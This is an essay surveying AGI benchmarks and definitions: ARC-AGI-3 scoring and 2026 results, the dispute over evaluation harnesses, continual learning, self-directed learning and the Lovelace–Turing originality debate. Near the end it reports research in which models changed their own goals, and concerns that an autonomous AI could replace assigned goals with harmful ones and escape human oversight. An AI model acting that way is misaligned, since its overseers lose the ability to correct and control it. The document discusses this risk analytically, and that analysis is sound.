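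E = min( (1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1·S<sub>1</sub> + 2·S<sub>2</sub> + … + n·S<sub>n</sub>) / (1 + … + n) )

and the final score is the average over all games. Suppose a machine matches the human baseline on levels 1, 2 and 4 of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on level 3, and never completes level 5. The weighted sum is 1 + 2 + 0.75 + 4 + 0 = 7.75, and dividing by 15 gives 51.7%. However brilliantly it had played the first four levels, it could not have scored more than 10/15, or 66.7%.

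*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. The two are similar but not identical, because a count of actions includes the moves a player needs to finish a level even when it knows all the rules. The foundation has separate estimates of the shortest possible solution for each level, so it could subtract those moves to isolate the actions used for exploring, but it doesn't do so in the official score.

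*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system can also compute for any length of time between moves without losing points. In terms of Chollet's ratio, the score is a fair proxy for experience within the game, but it doesn't account for priors at all.

### One game from the inside

A new player of the game tu93 sees a grid of coloured cells and does not know that it is a maze, which cells are walls, or which cell is the player. Pressing a key and comparing the picture before and after should show which cell is the player, and bumping into things shows which cells are walls. The game then adds guards, which the player has to fight, and moving patrols, so a corridor that is clear now may be blocked by the time the player gets there.

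ARC Prize describes how GPT-6 Astra approached the game in a set-up that let the model write and run code. It started with navigation and wrote a program called maze_solver.py. It put the rules of fighting into combat_solver.py and the movements of the patrols into patrol_solver.py. Another program, sync_state.py, compared the predictions from the model's rules with what happened in the game. A mismatch would show that a rule was wrong before the error wasted many moves.

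Once the programs were right, Astra could test routes in them and then press only the keys for a good one. This is why a system that understands a game also tends to play it efficiently. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats this run as evidence about the model and its tools together and keeps it separate from the official scores.

In the official runs Astra had no such tools, but its notes followed a similar method. In the game s5i5, the player clicks on controls to lengthen, shorten and rotate coloured parts. One of Astra's notes on this game, in a shorthand it invented during play, reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours and the last number in each step is a length.

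### The scores of 2026

A small neural network won a preview competition in the summer of 2025. It learned by reinforcement which actions would change the image, and it scored 12.58% on three hidden games, mostly by exploring as much as it could. The frontier models of March 2026 scored far lower, and the next generation did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

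The table gives the main results on the semi-private games. The standard harness is an interface ARC Prize uses for every model. The provider adapter adds the memory features that the model's developer supplies.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Grok 4.20 | 0.1% | |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.4% | |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
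| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra was the first model for which ARC Prize reported adapter runs, so the earlier scores belong in the standard-harness column. The standard-harness scores in the last three rows come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, an account of the results that the foundation released on 4 December.

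With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra needed on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. The foundation had expected that even a machine that could finish the games would explore far more than a person does, and that efficiency would still separate machines from people. Instead, frontier models tend either to misunderstand a game or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people.

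Success on the older puzzles does not guarantee this. Inkling 2 Small, a model that Thinking Machines released in November, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. It is evidently better at finding a rule in examples chosen for it than at working out what to look at, though the harness may account for part of the gap.

The December results also covered the annual competition, in which entries run offline on limited hardware. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Four teams scored above the 85% threshold the foundation had set for its grand prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize for that track has not been won. Faisal reports 8,466 teams across the two tracks.

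*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the high-ranking entries, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder started with an openly available Qwen model with 176 billion parameters and compressed it to run on a single graphics card. The system makes a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules, and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files so that they aren't lost when its input fills up. Frieder did not train the system on the test games but did train one of the selected versions by reinforcement learning, and credits the score to many design and training choices together. A good part of the skill therefore came from a person who knew what kind of game was coming, and the foundation's official leaderboard tries to exclude that kind of preparation.

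### The dispute over harnesses

GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ by 37 points. Both runs used the same games and weights but handled memory differently. The standard harness passes on only the notes that a model writes in its visible replies. The provider adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and condenses long records.

OpenAI had argued for both features in July, after switching them on for GPT-5.6 Sol. It trains its models to think privately before they act and to have that thinking available later, and its products work the same way. OpenAI argued that a test that deletes the thinking after every move therefore doesn't measure the model as people use it. It also found the standard set-up wasteful, because Sol produced six times as much output there as it did with both features on.

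ARC Prize argues for a common interface partly on grounds of fairness. If every company uses its own software, a difference in scores may reflect the software rather than the model. The foundation also argues that the standard harness provides everything a player needs, and that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what is worth writing down. People manage the tests without any special equipment. Harnesses written with the games in mind are a further concern because they can include the builder's own understanding of the games, as did one that mastered one game and failed completely at another.

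But the adapter differs from that kind of harness because it contains no advice about games, and OpenAI uses the same features in ordinary products. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that the most general ideas from outside harnesses would be built into the models' own services, as step-by-step reasoning had been. The comparison with people also favours OpenAI on this point, because the human testers had no tools but could remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

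Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, draws a stronger conclusion from ARC Prize's figures for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

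Astra scores 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. Constantin is right that memory mattered more than effort here, and that the popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% mixes two tests. On the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large gain in two months.

The headline overstates the harness's role, though. Sol had the same two features and scored only 38.3%, even on the easier public games. If the harness were the source of Astra's score, Sol should have come much closer to it. The adapter lets a model keep what it has learned, so the score still depends on how well the model learns.

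I think both the adapter scores and the standard scores matter when judging how efficiently a system learns.

Runs with the adapter are better evidence of whether a system can work out an unfamiliar game from a few moves, because the system keeps what it has worked out. Runs with the standard harness also test whether it can choose what to write down, a useful skill in itself. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness but trails it by about two with the adapter.

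### What near-perfect scores leave open

In April, *ARC-AGI-3* said that reasoning models depended on existing knowledge of a domain, and gave their limited ability in new domains as a key reason they fell short of AGI. Five months later, Astra played games it had not seen before, without instructions, and used only in-context learning to learn most levels in fewer moves than the human baseline. This result challenges the view that such models can only repeat what they have practised.

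Some of the rise in scores from below 1% may have had little to do with learning. The models receive each picture as a grid of numbers, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues in its subtitle that perception, not planning, governs performance on these games. ARC Prize rejects this because Claude Opus 4.6 nearly mastered one game through the same interface once it had the right harness. But that harness let the model run code on the record of past frames, so the code may have handled some of the perception.

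The games are also closed and deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one careful observation can establish a rule. A doctor who sees one patient improve after taking a new drug learns much less, because the patient might have improved anyway. The player also finds out for certain when it has won, an advantage that few people starting a business or a research project have.

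Astra's priors in each game were whatever it had absorbed in pretraining, which probably included a lot about mazes and video games. The designers kept words out of tu93, but Astra still named one of its programs after patrols. Human testers also bring a lifetime of experience, and many have surely played video games. Nobody has measured either side's priors in the units of Chollet's ratio, so nobody can say whether Astra is more like system A in the example above, which learned a lot from a little, or system C, which already knew most of it.

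Practice on similar games is harder still to rule out. The format has been public since the preview in 2025, and outsiders cannot see how many similar games a developer generated for training. The nearly flat scores in the adapter column are consistent with a model so familiar with this kind of game that it barely needed to deliberate, but also with one that learns quickly and reasons in its visible notes. A useful experiment would vary the priors while keeping the test the same. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, is a small step in that direction. According to Faisal, it scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, which is far below the winners but well above the best competition score of 2025.

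The score also does not account for the money or computation used. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. People would still do far better on a measure of efficiency that included money or computation, though the price of a given level of AI performance tends to fall quickly.

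The foundation said at the launch that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, should appear in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will include tasks that require new ideas.

### Adaptability instead of human-like generality

All the ARC tests take people as their standard. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a mistake because people are not strictly general. They are good at what their ancestors needed, such as recognising faces and walking over rough ground, but poor at multiplying long numbers. A machine that copied this range of abilities would have the same gaps.

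They propose a different goal, which they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system would have it if it could learn to outperform people at anything important that they do, and could also fill gaps in what people can do. It would not need all these skills at once. One system might specialise in folding proteins and another in scheduling trains, and the measure would be how quickly each could learn the skill it needed.

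Goldfeder and colleagues keep Chollet's emphasis on learning but drop his restriction to the human range of tasks. Chollet had agreed that human intelligence is specialised. He chose the human range anyway, because a measure of efficiency means little until someone specifies which tasks it covers, and because people are the only example of broad intelligence available for comparison. Goldfeder and colleagues' standard also requires someone to choose the tasks, by deciding which ones are important. It is higher than ARC's standard in one respect, because matching the median player would not be enough. Even a system that learned a new game in half as many moves as a person would still have to become better at it than the best human players.

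The definition does not specify who arranges the learning. If engineers could gather data and retrain a system for any new job in an afternoon, the system would adapt faster than any person, but it would need the engineers again whenever the job changed.

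## The view that a general intelligence must direct its own learning

People who hold that a general intelligence must direct its own learning would not count such a system as one, however quickly it can be retrained. Suppose a parcel company uses a model to read handwritten addresses, and customers from a new region write their sevens in a way the model misreads. Someone has to notice the complaints, collect and label samples, decide how many old samples to mix in, run the training, and check that the model still reads other customers' sevens. A new employee sorting parcels would notice the unfamiliar sevens, ask a colleague about them, and read them correctly by the end of the week. It seems fair to say that the company learned the new handwriting, with the model as one of its tools.

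Dupoux and colleagues describe learning in current AI as outsourced to human experts. This is a problem because real life always contains rare cases that the training data missed, and the world keeps changing after training ends. Engineers can adapt a model with further training, but this is not guaranteed to work, because nobody built the model to be adaptable.

People don't direct all of their own learning. Parents choose their toys, schools choose the syllabus, and evolution has shaped the brain they are born with. Dupoux and colleagues accept this and count being taught as one of the ways of learning. But a pupil can decide how much to trust a teacher and keeps learning after school. Data scientists choose a language model's sources beforehand, so the model doesn't judge them in this way during training.

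A defender of the performance view can reply that it doesn't matter who does this work as long as the new version reads the sevens. That reply is good for a parcel company with a data team, but weaker for a household robot that has to learn one family's cupboards and habits without visits from an engineer.

### Observation, action and a controller

The architecture that Dupoux and colleagues propose has three parts.

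System A learns from observation. It takes in pictures, sounds or text, predicts one part from another, and adjusts itself to reduce the error. Language model pretraining works this way, as does much of infants' learning before they can move around. At six months, infants can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces and lost the ability with monkeys. System A cannot decide what data it needs next, and it has difficulty distinguishing causes from coincidences by observation alone.

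System B learns from action. It looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises

J(π) = E[ Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> · r(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) ]

Here s<sub>t</sub> is the state of the world at step t, a<sub>t</sub> is the action, r is the reward, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over everything that might happen. Toddlers learn to walk in roughly this way, rolling, crawling and falling until something works rather than starting by copying adults. System B can find solutions that nobody has shown it, but it often needs a huge number of attempts, and it depends on a well-specified reward.

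Each system can help the other. A robot with many joints has far too many possible movements to try at random. System A can reduce what the robot sees to a few useful features and learn a world model that predicts the results of actions, so System B can test most actions in the model instead of physically. System B can turn the camera or pick up an object, which gives System A more informative observations.

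System M, the controller, switches between these ways of learning. It monitors a few simple signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty, low energy, or a face looking straight at the robot, but doesn't process the pictures or motor commands itself. Depending on these signals, it opens and closes the connections between the senses, the motors, Systems A and B, and a memory of past events.

An unfamiliar latch might raise a robot's prediction errors. System M then has System B manipulate the latch and sends the results to System A. If the errors stay high and a person opens the latch, System M directs the robot's attention to the person's hands. Once System A predicts the latch's behavior well, System M switches from exploring to planning. At night, System M disconnects the cameras and motors and replays the day's events from memory, as sleeping animals do.

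System M itself would not learn. Dupoux and colleagues propose fixing its rules in advance and finding good ones by imitating evolution. A set of numbers, φ, serves as a genome that determines the starting state of Systems A and B and the rules of System M. The agent learns throughout a simulated life, and an outer program then scores the whole life and adjusts φ for the next generation. Because each life provides only one data point, the method would require millions of simulated lives. The proposal is a blueprint, and in March 2026 Dupoux and colleagues thought fully autonomous learners of broad scope were probably decades away.

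Even this agent would only partly direct its own learning, because it would choose what to learn and when but could not revise the rules it used to choose.

### Experience instead of human data

Silver and Sutton (2025) reach a similar position in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. They argue that developers have used, or will soon use, most of the high-quality human data that could still improve a strong system, and that this data doesn't contain new theorems or inventions. A fixed method of generating artificial data isn't enough, because an improving system soon outgrows it. The data has to improve along with the learner, and they think the learner can produce such data by interacting with the world. Their example is AlphaProof, which started with about a hundred thousand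 formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

They require four things of future agents:

- *Long streams of experience.* An agent should carry what it learns across months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation. A language tutor, for example, could notice in spring that a student still makes the mistakes of the previous autumn.
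- *Grounded actions and observations.* It should act through software, sensors and machines, and not only exchange text with people.
- *Grounded rewards.* Its rewards should come from the consequences of its actions. An expert who rates a cake recipe on paper is judging it in advance, and an agent trained on such ratings can't discover a recipe that the expert underrates. A person who eats the cake and reports how it tasted provides a grounded reward.
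- *Planning from experience.* It should predict the effects of its actions with a world model that it keeps correcting. Silver and Sutton point out that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that only contact with the world could have corrected it.

Silver and Sutton write that agents trained in the human-centred way cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. GPT-6 Astra, which was first trained on human text, has since helped to prove a new result about prime numbers. This shows that pretraining on human data doesn't by itself prevent discovery, but it doesn't refute their argument if the decisive training was practice on problems with checkable answers, which is a form of experience. Silver has since founded a company to build a learner without pretraining, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* by Huang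 and Lin, who invested in the company.

The argument is mainly about how to reach superhuman ability. Someone could accept all of it and still call a system trained entirely on human data an AGI, as long as it matched people in every area.

### Choosing what to learn

An agent that selects its own experience needs a way to judge which experiences are worth having. Researchers have tried several internal rewards, which the agent computes for itself in addition to any reward from outside. A novelty reward is high in situations the agent has rarely encountered. A prediction-error reward is high when the agent's forecast is wrong. A learning-progress reward is high when its forecasts are improving.

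Suppose a robot has three things in its room: a lamp with a switch, a toy piano, and a television that shows only random static. It guesses whether the switch will turn the lamp on, which note a key will play, or whether the dot in the middle of the next television picture will be black or white. The table shows how many of ten guesses are wrong in each round it spends on an object. (The numbers are invented, and those for the static are averages.)

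| Round | Lamp | Piano | Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose the robot tries everything once and then always returns to the object with the highest recent reward. If it gets a point for each wrong guess, it starts with the piano. After the third round, the piano gives only 4 points, while the static still gives 5. The robot then switches to the television and never masters the piano. It stays with the static because nobody can learn to predict random dots, so its errors never fall. A simple novelty reward has a similar flaw, since almost every picture of static is new to the robot.

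If the reward is instead the fall in errors from one round to the next, and the robot tries everything twice before choosing, it earns 9 − 7 = 2 points from the piano, 1 from the lamp and 0 from the static. It chooses the piano and earns 3, 2 and 2 points over the next three rounds. By then it knows every key, so the reward drops to zero and the robot has a reason to look for something else.

Rewarding learning progress also has problems. The robot's errors on the static would vary by chance, perhaps falling from 6 to 4, so it has to average over many rounds to avoid mistaking luck for progress. It may also give up on a subject where progress comes only after long effort. And it could make steady progress for years by memorizing a telephone directory, so the reward does not distinguish useful from useless knowledge.

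Infants seem to do something similar. Dupoux and colleagues cite evidence that infants pay most attention to sequences of intermediate complexity. Engineers have used curiosity rewards successfully in video games, but applications to robots are still limited.

### Learning that lasts

Choosing good experiences is of little use if each new lesson erases an earlier one. Continual learning means acquiring knowledge and skills one after another without losing the old ones. Neural networks are bad at this, and their loss of old abilities is called catastrophic forgetting.

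A network with two weights shows how learning a new answer can spoil an old one. The network computes w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, both weights are 1, and it correctly gives 2 for the input (1, 1). Now it has to learn to give 3 for the input (1, 0). Because x<sub>2</sub> is 0, training leaves the second weight unchanged and raises the first to 3, so the old input now gives 3 + 1 = 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would have produced both correct answers, but training on the new example alone can't change the second weight. In a large network, each weight contributes to many skills, and training on one skill can disturb the others.

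Training on the old and new examples together would have found the right weights. This remedy is called rehearsal, and *CLaaS* (2026) notes that the old examples can be stored or generated by the model. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) reports that models forget less when they train on their own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, than when they train on material from elsewhere, which pulls them further from their earlier behaviour.

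O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained a small model on twenty invented facts, one at a time, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When they taught each fact by repeating a statement of it, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts after training on all twenty. When they used 24 varied examples for each fact, it answered 46%. In a further experiment, whether the model remembered a fact depended on how they taught the later facts, and hardly at all on how they had taught that fact. Even when the model failed every question about a fact, it typically kept more than half of the increase in probability that training had given to a sentence stating the fact.

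A system can instead keep its weights fixed and store what it learns in notes. When O'Neill and colleagues put the relevant fact in the prompt, the original model answered 91% of the questions, though the marking was more lenient. People can read and correct notes, and other models can use them. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that the experience stored by one agent with fixed weights also helped agents built on different models.

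But notes have limits too. The system has to find the right note at the right moment and fit it into its input, and some skills, such as recognizing every way people write a seven, are hard to write down. Notes can also cause forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) adapted a model with 8 billion parameters to tool use, then financial questions, then biology. A method that only rewrote the model's instructions raised its financial score by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after the biology stage, although no weight had changed. The only method that ended with all three scores at or above their starting levels changed the weights while keeping the model close to its own previous answers. However, methods of this kind were slow to replace outdated facts from Wikipedia. Reinforcement learning updated those facts best but was sensitive to errors in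 the reward.

The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests systems with fixed weights on 120 jobs, each made up of five assignments that build on one another. In one job, the system maintains an old processor design. It must list the changes in newer versions, diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the repairs, get them through a security review and write a notice for customers. The system can carry notes and skills from job to job. To pass an assignment, it must meet every item on a checklist, which averages about 27 items, and a failure ends the job. In results from the autumn of 2026, Claude Opus 5 did best of the eleven models tested, which did not include GPT-6 Astra. It passed 42.2% of the assignments with one attempt each, and 47.7% with feedback and a second attempt. It completed 28 of the 120 jobs.

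These scores measure how much work the systems completed, but not how much they learned. With feedback, the median system passed the first assignment in 62.5% of jobs and all five in 8.3%. A system that learned nothing and had a 62.5% chance of passing each assignment would complete 0.625<sup>5</sup>, or 9.5%, of the jobs. Later assignments have longer checklists, so learning may have offset some of the added difficulty. To find out, testers would have to compare each system with a copy whose notes they erase, and the exam's designers suggest such a comparison between jobs.

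In the other result, a model changed its own weights. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its weights, its graded answers to practice problems in mathematics, and a limited number of test runs. They blocked the usual training methods, so the model had to work out each change by reasoning. Before the edits, it sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of space, and on one problem it wrote the same sentence 549 times and never answered. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points and reduced the number of answers that ran out of space. In five of the first eight sessions with an extra check on reserved problems, it withdrew its edit and kept its original weights. Smaller models from the same family either made no edit or made edits that damaged them.

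This is self-directed learning on a small scale, because the model diagnosed a fault, decided what to change and judged whether the change had worked. But people chose the subject, graded the practice answers and told the model to improve. Each session started again from the original weights, so the edits did not build on one another. The gain may have come more from correcting a faulty behaviour than from learning new mathematics.

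### Goals and standards of one's own

Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term "strong autonomy" for a system that sets its own values as well as its own goals. Many systems already set themselves smaller goals. One technique lets a robot learn from failure by changing the goal afterwards. If the robot tries to push a puck to the left corner and the puck ends up in the middle, the robot stores the attempt as a successful push to the middle. Other methods generate tasks just beyond the agent's current ability. In both cases, people have decided what kinds of things can be goals and what the practice is for.

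The *Continual Learning Exam* ranks such abilities in five tiers. On the first, fixed rules determine what the agent learns from and when. On the second, the agent makes these decisions within a familiar kind of task, and on the third it does so in unfamiliar fields. On the fourth, it designs its own investigations of a problem that somebody else has set. On the fifth, it also chooses the problems. The paper places current agents on the first tier, with early signs of the second.

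The enactive view, which comes from philosophy and cognitive science, requires more than self-chosen problems. It holds that perceiving and thinking are things a living body does in dealing with its surroundings. Sugar matters to a bacterium because the bacterium will die without it, whereas a chess program has no such stake in winning. The bacterium's need to stay alive sets the standard by which its movements succeed or fail, so no designer had to supply one.

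In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) ask whether a machine can judge its own behaviour, and whether the standards it uses are its own. A system trained on labelled examples fails on both counts, because people supply the labels. A thermostat can register how far the room is from the set temperature, but somebody else chose that temperature. A reinforcement learner can also judge a course of action by its later results, but its reward still comes from outside. Curiosity and self-generated goals make the standards less dependent on people. Rafiee and Sutton conclude that no existing system has standards that arise from its own organisation.

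They also write that large language models can't evaluate their own outputs without external signals. This is too strong as a description of what models do in practice. GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to compare its predictions about a game with what happened, and the model that Fan and colleagues tested rejected several of its own edits. Both relied on outside feedback, but people do too, for example when they taste a soup they are cooking. These examples don't contradict the point about the origin of the standards, since people had told both models what to aim for.

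### Whether a machine should choose its own goals

One reply is that a system's intelligence does not depend on where its goals come from. A surgeon whose hospital assigns every patient is no less intelligent than one who chooses her own patients. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn with as little human data as possible, but they still let users set the goals. In their example, a person asks for help with fitness, and a neural network turns the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The reward is later corrected based on how satisfied the user is. They also argue that even a simple goal can require a wide range of skills in a complex world. If so, a system could become generally intelligent by pursuing a goal that somebody gave it.

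I find this reply convincing against the enactive view as a definition of intelligence, but less convincing against the demand that an intelligence set its own goals. Finding a question worth asking is a skill, and a scientist who could only answer other people's questions would lack it. An assistant told to find out something important about bacteria would also need that skill, even though it would have no ultimate aims of its own. The ability to choose good goals can therefore be part of general intelligence even if independence from human aims is not.

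That independence may also be dangerous. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) use a scale on which a system first achieves set objectives, then adapts to changes in its environment, and at the highest level develops its own objectives. They oppose such systems without responsible human oversight, and they set no date after which this would become acceptable. Their main reason is that a system might replace the goal people gave it with one that threatens humanity, and they cite experiments in which leading models changed their goals. Their argument is about what people should build, and it leaves open whether a system without its own objectives could be an AGI.

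Autonomy in learning alone creates some of the danger. Dupoux and colleagues warn that the more freely a system explores, the harder it becomes to guarantee that it keeps to its intended objectives. Internal rewards can also go wrong, as they do in animals that become addicted. In addition, a safety test only assesses a system as it is on the day, and a system that keeps learning will be different a month later. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that long-running agents give people fewer chances to intervene, but argue that an agent that keeps learning could notice that people are unhappy with its behavior and change it, which a fixed system can't do.

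### What would count as passing

The different versions of the view call for different tests:

| Requirement | A test of it |
|---|---|
| Directs its own learning | Give the system an unfamiliar job that keeps changing for several months. Allow no engineers, record all the help it gets, and compare it with a human newcomer. |
| Keeps what it learns | Compare the system with a copy that loses its notes and weight changes before each new task, and retest both on old skills. |
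| Chooses what to learn | Offer material that it already knows, material that it could learn and pure noise. Record how it spends its time, then test it without warning. |
| Sets worthwhile goals | Give it only a broad field. Experts then rate the questions it pursues, mixed with questions from people, without knowing which are which. |
| Has standards of its own | No agreed test. |

Dupoux and colleagues suggested comparing how many attempts people and machines need to learn a new video game. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the human baseline, although its weights stayed fixed during play and engineers had arranged all of its training. A system can therefore pass a test of learning speed without directing its own learning in the sense Dupoux and colleagues mean, so the test must also record the help the system received.

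In discussing the enactive requirement, Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance would mean for a machine, and mention its battery, hardware and learned skills as possible things to maintain. Seeing a robot keep its battery charged would be only weak evidence that it meets the requirement, because manufacturers program many robot vacuum cleaners to return to their chargers when they run low.

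## The objection that learned systems depend on human knowledge

Rafiee and Sutton ask whether a machine's standards are its own, and people have long asked the same about its knowledge. In the 1830s Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a programmable calculating machine that he never built. In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), the English mathematician Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerating its powers and wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She thought it could carry out any analysis that people knew how to order but could not anticipate a truth they had not yet reached.

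### Turing's reply and the child machine

Turing discussed Lovelace's remark in the 1950 paper that introduced the imitation game. He thought she had no evidence to make her expect more of the engine, but that it might still have been capable of more. It was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that learns.

Some critics put the objection differently and said that a machine can never do anything new. Turing answered that a person's original work might also be "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". Others said that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, and that these critics wrongly assumed a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. The rules of multiplication determine the prime factors of every 600-digit number, yet someone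 who knows the rules perfectly may never find those factors. A machine that only works out the consequences of what people gave it can therefore still produce results they didn't know.

Turing also proposed a way to build a machine that would play his game well. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that programming an adult mind directly would take about sixty people fifty years. He thought it would be quicker to program something like a child's mind, which he hoped would resemble a new notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then educate it. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who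 finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy.

Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments, as reinforcement learning does today. But these signals carry very little information. Turing remarked that a child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. The teacher would therefore also need a language for giving the machine facts and instructions.

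Turing's learning machine was thus supposed to depend on human knowledge from the start, and he did not count this against it. He asked instead what the machine would do with an idea once it had one. He compared minds to atomic piles. In a small pile, each neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. In a simple mathematical version of the comparison, each idea leads on average to *r* further ideas. If *r* is below 1, one idea from outside produces

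1 + r + r<sup>2</sup> + … = 1 / (1 − r)

ideas in total, counting itself. That is 2 ideas if *r* is 0.5 and 10 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit. Turing thought that most human minds were below this threshold and only a few above it, and he asked whether a machine could be above it too.

### Four claims in one objection

People who say that a language model "only" draws on human knowledge may mean any of four things.

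| Claim | Premises | Conclusion | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | People did the thinking that the training text records. Credit for an answer belongs to whoever did the thinking behind it. | The intelligence in a model's answers belongs to the people who wrote the text. | A good answer that depends on reasoning nobody had written down |
| Ceiling | Training teaches a model to imitate people. An imitator can at best equal its sources. | A model cannot surpass the people it learned from. | A model that learned from people and outperforms all of them at some task |
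| Recall | The training data contains the test questions or close relatives of them. A model can repeat a stored answer without reasoning. | What looks like reasoning is retrieval. | Equal success on equally hard questions that the training data could not have contained |
| Supply | Models improve by training on more human data. The stock of good human data is limited. | Progress stops when developers have used the stock. | Continued improvement without new human data |

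One of these claims can be false while another is true. If a model found a cure for a disease, the discovery would refute the ceiling claim, but the model's owners might still owe something to the researchers whose papers it was trained on.

The credit claim can be partly tested. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi write in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that someone with access to a model and its training data can trace an output back to individual texts and their authors. Such a trace shows which texts made the answer more likely, but not that any of them contained it. The claim also relies on a principle about who deserves credit, which no experiment can test. If we applied that principle consistently, a student who learned algebra from a textbook would deserve no credit for solving a new equation. Most people would give some credit to both the student and the textbook's author.

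Contrary to the ceiling claim, a model that learns from many people at once can outperform each of them. Suppose 101 people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A model that learns to give their most common answer will be right about 98% of the time by imitation alone. Edwin Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in chess in 2024. Their model, trained on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, played at a level of about 1,500 when it kept to the moves to which it assigned the highest probability.

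Averaging doesn't help when everybody makes the same mistake. If all 101 people believe that heavy stones fall faster than light ones, the model will reproduce the error. The ceiling claim is most plausible for errors that a whole culture shares, which somebody has to correct by observing the world. The claim also assumes that training is only imitation. That was mostly true of the language models of 2020, but developers now also train models by reinforcement learning against verifiers, which reward a correct proof whether or not any person would have written it.

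The recall claim goes further than its premises support. A model that has seen the answers may still be able to reason, though its score is no longer evidence that it can. This problem, known as contamination, affects nearly every published test to varying degrees. The training data may contain the exact questions, a translation or paraphrase of them, an article that explains how the test works, or thousands of similar problems. Developers can search their data for word-for-word matches with a test, but this misses paraphrases, and outsiders can't search a closed model's training data at all.

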